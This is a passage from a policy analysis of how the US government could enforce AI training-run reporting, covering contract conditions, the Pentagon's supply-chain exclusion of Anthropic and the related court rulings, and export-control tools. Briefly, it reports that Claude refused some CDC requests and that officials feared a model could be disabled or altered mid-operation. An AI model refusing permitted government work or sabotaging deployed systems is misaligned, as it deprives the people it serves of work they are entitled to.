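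The $100 million test may be harder to apply than it looks, because a company may receive far less than its contract's ceiling. Four frontier developers won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million, according to The Vanguard USA. All four would meet the test immediately if the regulations counted ceilings, but a company could stay exempt for years if they counted only money spent.

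The rule on borrowed models creates another problem. A consulting firm with a $150 million defence contract built on Developer A's model would be a covered contractor, so it would have to report on the security of a model it didn't make. It may know nothing about who has access to the weights, and to keep its contract it would have to ask Developer A for that information. The bill could therefore put pressure on developers through their customers as well as directly.

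S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and would lapse at the end of the present Congress if it did not pass. According to Fox, Banks has also described a provision in the annual defence bill that would make AI companies with government contracts report potential insider threats. Fox reports that he is particularly concerned about Chinese nationals working in American laboratories. It is unclear whether the provision is the text of S. 5601 or something narrower.

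### Passing a review instead of filing a report

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, proposed a stricter condition in May 2026. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended giving federal contracts only to developers that had completed a government evaluation and received approval before releasing a model. The proposal followed the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could make complex cyberattacks easier (Godoy, 2026, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*).

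The condition would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million on computation for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that have at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI. The group preferred dollar thresholds because a model's abilities now depend partly on the software and computing power around it, which a count of training operations can miss. Affiliates would count together so that a firm could not avoid the condition by splitting itself up. Reviewers would test for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within NIST that already tests models under voluntary agreements, would supply the technical expertise.

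ARI's proposal would make eligibility depend on an official's opinion of the model, whereas under 31 U.S.C. 1354 a developer controls its own eligibility because it can always file a report. ARI's approach could keep dangerous systems out of government and give developers a strong reason to cooperate with the tests. But an administration could also use the review to punish a company it disliked. ARI evidently saw this danger, because it asked for reviewers to step aside when their part of government was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer.

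The letter paired the contract condition with two measures for firms that do not sell to the government. One was a reporting order under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, the Cold War law behind President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement. Wilfully refusing information under that law is a crime punishable by at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which would be trivial to a frontier developer. The other was a permanent Commerce Department office with power to impose civil penalties, which would need an act of Congress.

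The White House did not adopt the contract condition. Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), of the law firm Mintz, report that Executive Order 14409 of June 2 instead created a voluntary arrangement, in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. A contract condition would differ from a licence because a firm could refuse the review and still sell to non-federal customers, but the difference would be small for a company that relied on federal sales.

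The administration has been willing to use contracts for purposes other than reporting. Whitford (2026), in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, called contracts the administration's mechanism for influencing frontier developers. According to Hecht and colleagues, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed national security agencies three days after the executive order to end contracts with companies that had "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policies. Because that test is based on conduct, a company can't satisfy it by filing reports.

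A president can remove a contract condition that was created by executive order. In 2022 the Biden administration proposed a FAR rule that would have treated large contractors as not responsible, and therefore ineligible for contracts, if they failed to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. The FAR Council withdrew the proposal in January 2025 without finishing the rule. ARI warned that the next administration could easily reverse an order, and urged President Trump to work with Congress to write the scheme into statute.

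### Reporting clauses in the 2027 defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes almost every year, is the most likely place for a condition on defence suppliers. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions. Several sections would impose reporting requirements on contractors, but none of the AI provisions that Field lists would deny a contract to a developer for failing to report a training run or a safety incident.

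Section 1502 of the House bill comes closest in subject. It would set up a programme across the Defense Department for reporting, analysing and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) found it unclear who would have to report under an earlier draft. That draft relied on encouraging people to report, by barring adverse contract action based solely on a good-faith report. Wiley warned that contractors might want more protection, since the department could still act on other evidence about the same incident.

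The House draft protected firms that report accidents, which is the reverse of a condition of award. The protection makes sense because engineers who expect a report to lose their employer a contract will be slow to write one. A law could also exclude firms that conceal accidents, but the House draft did not. The Senate committee's summary includes a central repository for incidents involving autonomous weapons and AI, but it also states no penalty for contractors that fail to report to it.

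The Senate bill is tougher on other subjects. Section 883 would require firms entering certain defence contracts to submit details of their operations related to China. The section list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also includes provisions on supply-chain risk information and foreign influence over contractors. These could affect AI developers, but they concern a firm's foreign ties and suppliers, so they might not cover a training run in the United States.

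Section 815 would attach a heavier consequence to a required document. Defence contractors would have to submit a plan for investing in production capacity or face limits on payments to shareholders, according to the committee's summary. Field adds that the department could suspend payments and limit the firm's future contracts if an attempt to fix the problem failed. More than three dozen industry associations have asked lawmakers to drop the section, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. They object to the limits on share buybacks, so their opposition is weak evidence of how industry would receive a simple filing rule.

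Section 1522 of the House bill would also let the department ban certain AI platforms and remove them from its systems. Officials could perhaps use this power against a developer that hid an incident, but they could also use it when no incident was hidden.

None of these sections was final by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the House and Senate still had to negotiate a common text, and that disputes over total spending and possible military action against Iran made the outcome uncertain. Lau and colleagues describe a late push to add limits on chip exports, which could leave less time for other AI provisions.

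### Should the bar lift when the firm files?

The existing laws end their bars in different ways, and this affects what a firm does both before and after it is caught. Suppose Developer A hides a run for six months, and the bar covers new orders as well as new contracts. (A rule limited to new contracts, like the one for the veterans' report, might not touch its $100 million a year in schedule orders.)

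| How the bar ends | Existing example | Likely cost to Developer A | Reason to file once caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| On filing | Veterans' employment report | Almost nothing if it files at once | Strong |
| After the period of concealment plus 90 days | Medicare rule on access to records, for individuals | About $75 million in lost orders, plus any contracts up for renewal | Strong, because each day of delay adds another |
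| After a fixed three years | The usual upper limit for debarment | About $500 million | Weak, unless filing shortens the term |
| When an agency certifies correction | Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act | Depends on how long the correction takes | Strong |

A bar that lifts once the firm files its report is the easiest to enforce. Officials can apply it routinely because it is hard to call a punishment when the firm can end it at any time, and because it does little harm to an agency that needs the product. Its weakness is that a firm can delay filing without losing any business. Developer A could say nothing for six months, then file on the morning before it bids.

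This matters less for the veterans' report, because employment figures are still useful a few months late. Officials want notice of a training run while they can still ask questions about it, but Developer A may have released the model by the time it needs its next contract. A fixed three-year exclusion makes early concealment expensive, but once excluded, a firm gains little by handing over the missing report. The government also loses a supplier for three years, so officials have more reason to look for an exception.

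The Medicare access rule avoids some of both problems, because the bar grows with the delay and can continue for a while after the firm cooperates. To apply it to training runs, the government would have to establish when the duty to report began, which could lead to a dispute over the computing logs. That date is easier to establish if the law requires regular filings, because each one has a deadline.

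### Firms that do not want the contract

A condition of award works only on firms that want the award. Start-up C sells nothing to the government and could ignore every rule described here. It might meet S. 5601's $1 billion spending test, but the bill would not cover it without $100 million in defence contracts. It might also meet ARI's test if it had spent $100 million on computation in the past year, but the resulting ineligibility would apply to contracts it has never sought.

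Developer A has more to lose, but its federal business is only 1 per cent of its revenue. If a report might delay a product worth billions, it could rationally give up that business and not report. This would be much harder for Cloud Firm B, which gets 15 per cent of its revenue from federal business. A developer that planned to use a model only inside the company would have no sales of that model to protect.

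Many software companies sell to agencies through resellers, so a rule that applies only to the bidder would require a report from the reseller but not from the developer. CMMC avoids this gap by extending its requirements to subcontractors that handle the protected information. S. 5601 avoids it in part by covering firms that build on someone else's model.

Congress can reach the remaining firms only with a duty that applies whether or not they sell to the government. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would create such a duty. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access to the models and information about their training before release. The agency would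 have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. A developer with no federal customers would care far more about losing the right to release its model on time than about losing a contract it never wanted. The bill would not cover models that are never deployed.

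## What did the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic show?

Congress has not yet applied a filing condition to AI training, but in 2026 the Defense Department excluded Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models. The dispute was over contract terms on how the military could use Claude, and nobody accused Anthropic of failing to report anything. (The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models were a separate action.) The case is still the best evidence of what happens when the government cuts off a leading AI company, because officials used powers that they might also use against a developer that hid a training run.

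### How the dispute began

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had a special version called Claude Gov, whose usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

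That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

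Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. He also raised the opposite possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused the terms on February 26.

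The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude even for its payroll.

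The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received them on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

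### Two exclusion laws

Hegseth used two laws that both let the government exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk", but define the term differently.

The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, applies only to the Defense Department. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The Secretary must consult procurement officials, then determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

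The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and any agency head can use it. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage certain information technology, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. It requires similar written findings, but the agency must also normally give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond before deciding. The agency can delay this step if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Once notified of the decision, the supplier has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

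Neither law requires a conviction, a listed cause or any finding that the firm lacks present responsibility.

| | Debarment | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for exclusion | Past misconduct and a present need to protect the government | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" covered technology |
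| Firm's chance to respond | 30 days, though exclusion usually starts with the notice | None in the statute | 30 days beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
| Reach | New contracts across the executive branch | Defense Department purchases for national security systems | The agency's own purchases, including technology its contractors use to do the work |
| Duration | Usually up to three years | No fixed end | No fixed end, but a yearly review |

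Neither law gave Hegseth the power to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory authority for that order.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately on March 9, one in California and one in Washington.

On March 26 Judge Lin temporarily blocked the President's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. She left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the appeal has since been on hold at both sides' request.

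The Washington appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during the war with Iran.

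From then on, the broad ban was blocked while the narrower exclusion from defence work continued. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims and made the block permanent. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

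### Does a supplier need bad intentions?

Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop sabotage, malicious code and similar threats. It had openly told the department what it would not allow, and a supplier that states its conditions while negotiating a contract is not committing sabotage.

The majority thought that motive was irrelevant. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority relied on the phrase "otherwise manipulate" and reasoned that Anthropic manipulates the design and operation of Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

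This also let the majority avoid contradicting Judge Lin. She had held that section 3252 was aimed at covert acts by an adversary, so a public disagreement over contract terms could not trigger it. Section 4713 refers to "any person", which the majority took to include a well-meaning American company.

Henderson thought that the 2018 law required the same malicious intent. Otherwise, she wrote, a contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Her objection is strong because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the statutory definition covers almost every AI company, and the main remaining limit is that the official's fear of harm must be reasonable.

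The government's best argument is that a commander who relies on Claude to run part of a defence system needs to know that it won't refuse an order during an attack, because a refusal could kill people even if the developer meant well. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Anthropic was free to criticise the department or decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government.

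The two courts also drew different conclusions from Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The majority treated the refusals as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could stop the government from doing its work. Judge Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

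The second incident concerned a military operation abroad. According to RedState, press articles that Anthropic submitted identified it as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The department said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the operation when speaking to a software supplier. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), says the majority accepted evidence that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would break its terms of use. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection.

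### Could the department have done something less drastic?

Both laws require the government to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The obvious less intrusive measure was to end the contract and buy from someone else, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

Judge Lin found that the department had repeated the statutory phrase without discussing any alternatives, either in its own files or in its letters to Congress. The government answered that ending its own contract would not stop other contractors from building Claude into products they sold to the military. Ordinary purchasing does leave that gap, but Michael's memo did not mention it, and Judge Lin pointed out that the government already had ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

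The appeals court was more deferential to the department. According to a law firm's analysis published on Mondaq, the majority held that the department had sufficiently shown it had no less restrictive option. The ruling makes that requirement much easier to satisfy. A future Secretary may need only show that concern about a supplier is reasonable and that its products could return through a subcontractor, as most AI models could.

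### Was it harmless to skip the notice?

Anthropic had known for months that the department disliked its terms, but officials acted on the risk memo without showing it to the company. Anthropic first saw the reasons in the litigation.

This mattered because the memo contained a serious mistake. The main concern in it was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The company submitted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. A new version needs separate testing and the department's approval. The government offered no contrary evidence and changed its argument, saying its real concern was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it.

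Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding if asked. She found that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond before losing its right to compete for government work. She relied partly on an August 18 decision in which the Washington appeals court said that Hesai should have had a chance to respond before the Pentagon put it on its list of Chinese military companies.

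The majority in Anthropic's case accepted that the department had not followed the procedure in the 2018 law but called the error harmless. According to Anthropic's rehearing petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority reasoned that earlier notice would not have changed the Secretary's mind. Steptoe reports that, on the constitutional claim, the majority found it enough that the department told Anthropic of the exclusion promptly and then gave it a fair opportunity to contest it.

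Hegseth may well not have changed his mind, but the more determined an official is, the easier it is to call the missing notice harmless, so the rule protects suppliers least when they most need it. The majority's view is easier to defend on the facts it thought important. Correcting the mistake about remote access would not have removed its concern, because Anthropic could still train the next version of Claude to refuse.

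### Was the designation punishment for speaking out?

Anthropic said the government was retaliating for its public comments on AI safety. The government said it had tolerated those comments for years and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term.

Judge Lin looked closely at what officials had written. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth complained in his announcement of the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for secret work. Hegseth's announcement came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

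She also relied on something the government had said in its own defence. If officials feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, then accepting the contract would not have removed the risk. She found the talks about a new contract, and later about Anthropic's Mythos model, hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage the military. (The government could reasonably want Mythos to find weaknesses in its networks while not trusting Claude in weapons, but it gave her no evidence to explain the difference.)

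According to Steptoe, the majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the department had acted against the company, but found no connection between the two. It saw the case as a contract dispute in which the department had removed a supplier for refusing an essential term.

The difference may come partly from what each court was reviewing. Judge Lin considered the President's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond what the department needed to protect itself. The appeals court reviewed only the section 4713 designation, which more closely resembled a purchasing decision. Still, the same memo and announcement lay behind both designations, so it is hard to see how the motives could have differed so much.

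### Further review

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full appeals court, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

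Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the rehearing petition on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive. If the full court takes the case, it may reject the majority's reading of "manipulate."

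### What the exclusion cost

The agreement was capped at $200 million over two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, which makes the agreement worth at most about 0.7 per cent of its revenue. The Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers told Judge Lin that the government had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Her injunction may be the reason it had not.

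In court, Anthropic estimated a much larger loss. It said that if all the measures took effect, they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the agreement and about 14 per cent of the February revenue rate, though a smaller share of the year's actual revenue if sales kept growing.

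These were the company's own forecasts, and it had a reason to make them large, but the government submitted no evidence against them. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

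The full measures were in force for less than a month before the injunction, so nobody knows whether the forecast was right. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Judge Lin gave these little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company. But the section 4713 designation was still in force at the time, so the reports suggest that exclusion from defence work alone did not stop Anthropic from growing. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported that by October the company was saying the blacklisting had cost it billions in lost business.

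Other contractors had to work out whether they were using Claude. The department asked some of them to certify that they were not, according to Mondaq. Under the purchasing rules for these exclusions, a bidder must make a "reasonable inquiry" before stating that it will not supply or use the excluded product. It must also report any use it discovers during the contract. Complying could be difficult for a software company whose programmers had used Claude to write code over several years. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had lost contracts and did not know what to do about products that already contained Claude's work.

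The ban's legal reach is narrower than many contractors feared. It applies to work under the contract, so contractors may generally keep using Claude in unrelated parts of their business. According to Mondaq, they need not remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. As of mid-October, the department had not posted the formal exclusion order in SAM.gov that Steptoe says is necessary to apply the exclusion broadly. Steptoe also notes that the department had suggested banning Claude from certain systems even when a contractor was not using it for government work, which may exceed its authority.

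The cost to the military is harder to measure, and the department does not seem to have published an estimate. Its deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities was September 30. The department needed months to replace Claude, and Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing it in the meantime, even though he had called the company a national security risk. Civilian agencies moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the President's announcement, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work that used it.

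### Using these laws against a developer that hides a training run

If the Commerce Department discovered that Developer A, the imaginary company with $30 billion in revenue, had hidden a training run, the Defense Secretary could use section 4713 much faster than an official could complete a debarment. In Anthropic's case, the formal designation came one week after the ultimatum. The first court order against any of the measures came 23 days later, and the first ruling on the designation that survived took more than six months.

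It is less clear that hiding a run would count as a supply-chain risk. Under the majority's reading, training a model is a way of manipulating it. As with debarment, the Secretary would have a much stronger case if the military was using the resulting model, because he could argue that he did not know what Developer A had trained it to do. Section 3252 would be harder to use whether or not the military was using the model. Concealment is closer than Anthropic's open refusal to the covert conduct Judge Lin described, but hiding a run from the Commerce Department is not the same as sabotaging a military system.

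For a regulator, the bigger attraction of exclusion is its effect on private customers. Developer A earns $300 million a year from federal agencies and $20.7 billion from other customers in the United States. If customers providing a tenth of that $20.7 billion left to protect their defence contracts, Developer A would lose about $2.1 billion a year, seven times its federal revenue. Section 4713 can cause some of this loss by making contractors remove the product from government work. The rest would depend on contractors dropping it elsewhere out of caution. The law does not require them to do so, and Judge Lin's ruling makes it risky for officials to order it.

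Late notice would cause more trouble in a reporting case than the majority's ruling suggests. If the Commerce Department had overestimated the size of the run, Developer A might need only a week's notice to prove the error from its computing logs. If it could respond only after the penalty took effect, its customers might have moved to a competitor by the time it proved it had no duty to report.

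These laws also give an excluded firm little reason to cooperate. An exclusion under section 4713 does not end automatically when the firm files a missing report, and the official who imposed it decides at each yearly review whether to keep it. Anthropic had not accepted the department's terms by November, although the injunction had removed much of the pressure to do so.

A reporting law could make retaliation harder to hide, because it is easier to check whether a firm filed a report than whether officials trust the firm. But a Secretary could still exclude a critic for filing late and ignore a friendlier company that did the same. To challenge that, the critic would need to know who else had filed late, and the government might keep those records confidential.

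## How can the government withdraw a firm's right to export chips or models?

Exclusion from federal contracts does little direct harm to a developer that sells mostly to private customers. Developer A earns about $9 billion a year from customers abroad, thirty times what it earns from federal agencies, so a penalty that stopped its foreign sales would hurt it far more. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, might be able to impose one under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its implementing rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS can act within hours, and courts have less power to review its decisions than to review a debarment. But its powers concern goods and technology that leave the country or reach foreign nationals, and a developer can train a model in Texas without exporting anything.

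### Licences, denial orders and lists

The EAR cover most non-military American goods, software and technology, but exporters can send the great majority of them to most countries without a licence. An exporter needs a licence when the item, destination, buyer or intended use raises a concern listed in the rules. BIS normally decides an application within 90 days, together with the State, Defense and Energy departments. If it intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant why and allow 20 days for a reply.

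BIS can also suspend or revoke a licence without notice. In May 2024 it revoked licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to the Chinese company Huawei. A firm can appeal against a refusal or revocation to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS.

A denial order is much broader because it covers items that need no licence, and it forbids anyone else to export to the named firm or help it to export. BIS's head of enforcement can sign a temporary denial order without hearing from the firm if they find it necessary to prevent an imminent violation of export rules. In June 2022, for example, BIS used one against three American companies that it accused of sending customers' technical drawings to China for 3D printing. A temporary order lasts up to 180 days, but BIS can renew it, as it has repeatedly done with Russian airlines.

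A final denial order punishes a violation that BIS has already proved or the firm has admitted. BIS sends a charging letter, and an administrative law judge hears the case unless the firm settles. BIS may suspend the order while the firm keeps the terms of its settlement and activate it if the firm breaks them, as it did against the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018. It can also deny export privileges for up to ten years to anyone convicted of certain crimes.

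The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people whose activities the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them the items that their listing covers, and BIS often refuses. A committee of several departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The EAR bar BIS from listing a US person, so it could not list Developer A, though it could perhaps list a subsidiary incorporated abroad. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had added no names since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

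BIS can impose a new licence requirement on a single firm by sending it an is-informed letter, which BIS does not publish. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it wrote a public rule.

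| Tool | Who it can hit | How fast | How long | Appeal inside the department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence refusal | Any applicant | Usually within 90 days | Until a new application succeeds | Under Secretary |
| Licence revocation | Any licence holder | At once | Until BIS grants a new licence | Under Secretary |
| Temporary denial order | Anyone BIS believes is about to break export rules | At once, without a hearing | Up to 180 days, renewable | Administrative law judge, then Under Secretary |
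| Final denial order | Anyone who has broken export rules or has a conviction for a listed crime | Months or years | Whatever the order states; up to ten years after a conviction | The judge recommends and the Under Secretary decides |
| Entity List | Foreign parties | No advance notice | No fixed end | Request to the committee for removal |
| Is-informed letter | Any exporter | At once | No fixed end | Under Secretary |

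The firm is unlikely to overturn the decision in court. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets a company ask a court to set aside an arbitrary decision. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it is much harder to win by showing that BIS got the facts wrong.

### Why an unreported run would not trigger a denial order

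Suppose Developer A trained its hidden model in Texas, on chips it bought in the United States. If it breaks a reporting law unrelated to exports, BIS has no export violation on which to base a final denial order and no imminent one to support a temporary order. Officials might look for an export violation in the project itself, for example by arguing that the firm released controlled technology to foreign engineers. They would need a rule that required a licence for that technology. The obvious candidate is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which extended export controls to model weights. But the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

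BIS could close the gap by putting the reporting duty into export law. Under the EAR, failing to file a report required by the rules, an order or a licence is already a violation. If Developer A held an export licence on condition that it report every training run above 10^26 operations, failing to report one would be an export violation, and BIS could revoke the licence or seek a denial order. The developer would object that a domestic training run has nothing to do with the licensed shipment. BIS has broad discretion over licence conditions, but it has apparently never tried one like this, and it could impose the condition only on firms that need a licence.

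Congress could close the gap completely by making a breach of the AI reporting law a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. Developer A would then face a denial order whether or not it held a licence. Procedures for charging letters, hearings and appeals already exist, so Congress would have to write few new ones.

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule requiring developers to report quarterly on training runs above 10^26 operations, but it never finalized the rule. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act rather than export law, so a developer that ignored the rule would have risked that Act's small penalties and kept its export rights.

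BIS could also deny export privileges after a conviction, because the crimes that allow this include the general federal offence of conspiracy. If Developer A's executives agreed to deceive the Commerce Department about a training run, prosecutors might charge them, and perhaps the firm, with conspiring to defraud the United States. A conviction would take years and require proof of an agreement to deceive, so this could not be the normal response to a missing report.

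### Export rights that depend on information

BIS has more often withdrawn export rights from foreign buyers that leave it without information. Its officers visit buyers to check that American goods are where they should be and are being used as promised. These end-use checks need the host government's permission, and China had delayed many of them. In October 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, set deadlines. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it slower and more burdensome. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would begin the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List.

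On the day it announced the policy, BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List. By December, China had allowed enough checks for BIS to remove about two dozen Chinese names. BIS moved nine Russian buyers to the Entity List because Russia, by then under heavy sanctions over Ukraine, had not allowed checks on them. The Chinese response is good evidence that threatening export rights can extract information, at least from a government that wants its companies to keep receiving American goods. But the policy was harsh on Chinese companies that would have welcomed inspectors, because they could lose their supplies if an official in Beijing refused the inspectors entry.

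The policy would suit AI reporting because BIS can act on missing information alone, without proving that the buyer misused anything. The consequences also increase in steps, which gives the other side time to comply before the worst one. The weakness is that the policy depends on BIS knowing what to check, so BIS could not start a 60-day clock on a training run it had never heard of.

Authorisations for foreign data centres go further by requiring regular reports. In 2024 BIS opened its "validated end user" programme to data centres, so that an operator it had vetted in advance could receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The operator must disclose details of its customers and security, accept inspections and report to BIS. BIS can withdraw the authorisation. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia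 each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

An operator in this position has a strong reason to report because its next shipment depends on doing so. The reports mostly cover who has the chips and who uses them. BIS could add a condition requiring the operator to report any customer's training run above 10^26 operations. This would be easier to defend than a condition about training in Texas because the run would use exported chips. However, the condition would place the duty on the data centre and might miss a developer that divided its run among several operators.

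### Who loses when BIS refuses a chip licence?

BIS has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to several dozen other countries, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres are. The rules classify chips mainly by "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Chips that score 4,800 or more are fully controlled, and some weaker chips also need a licence or advance notice to BIS.

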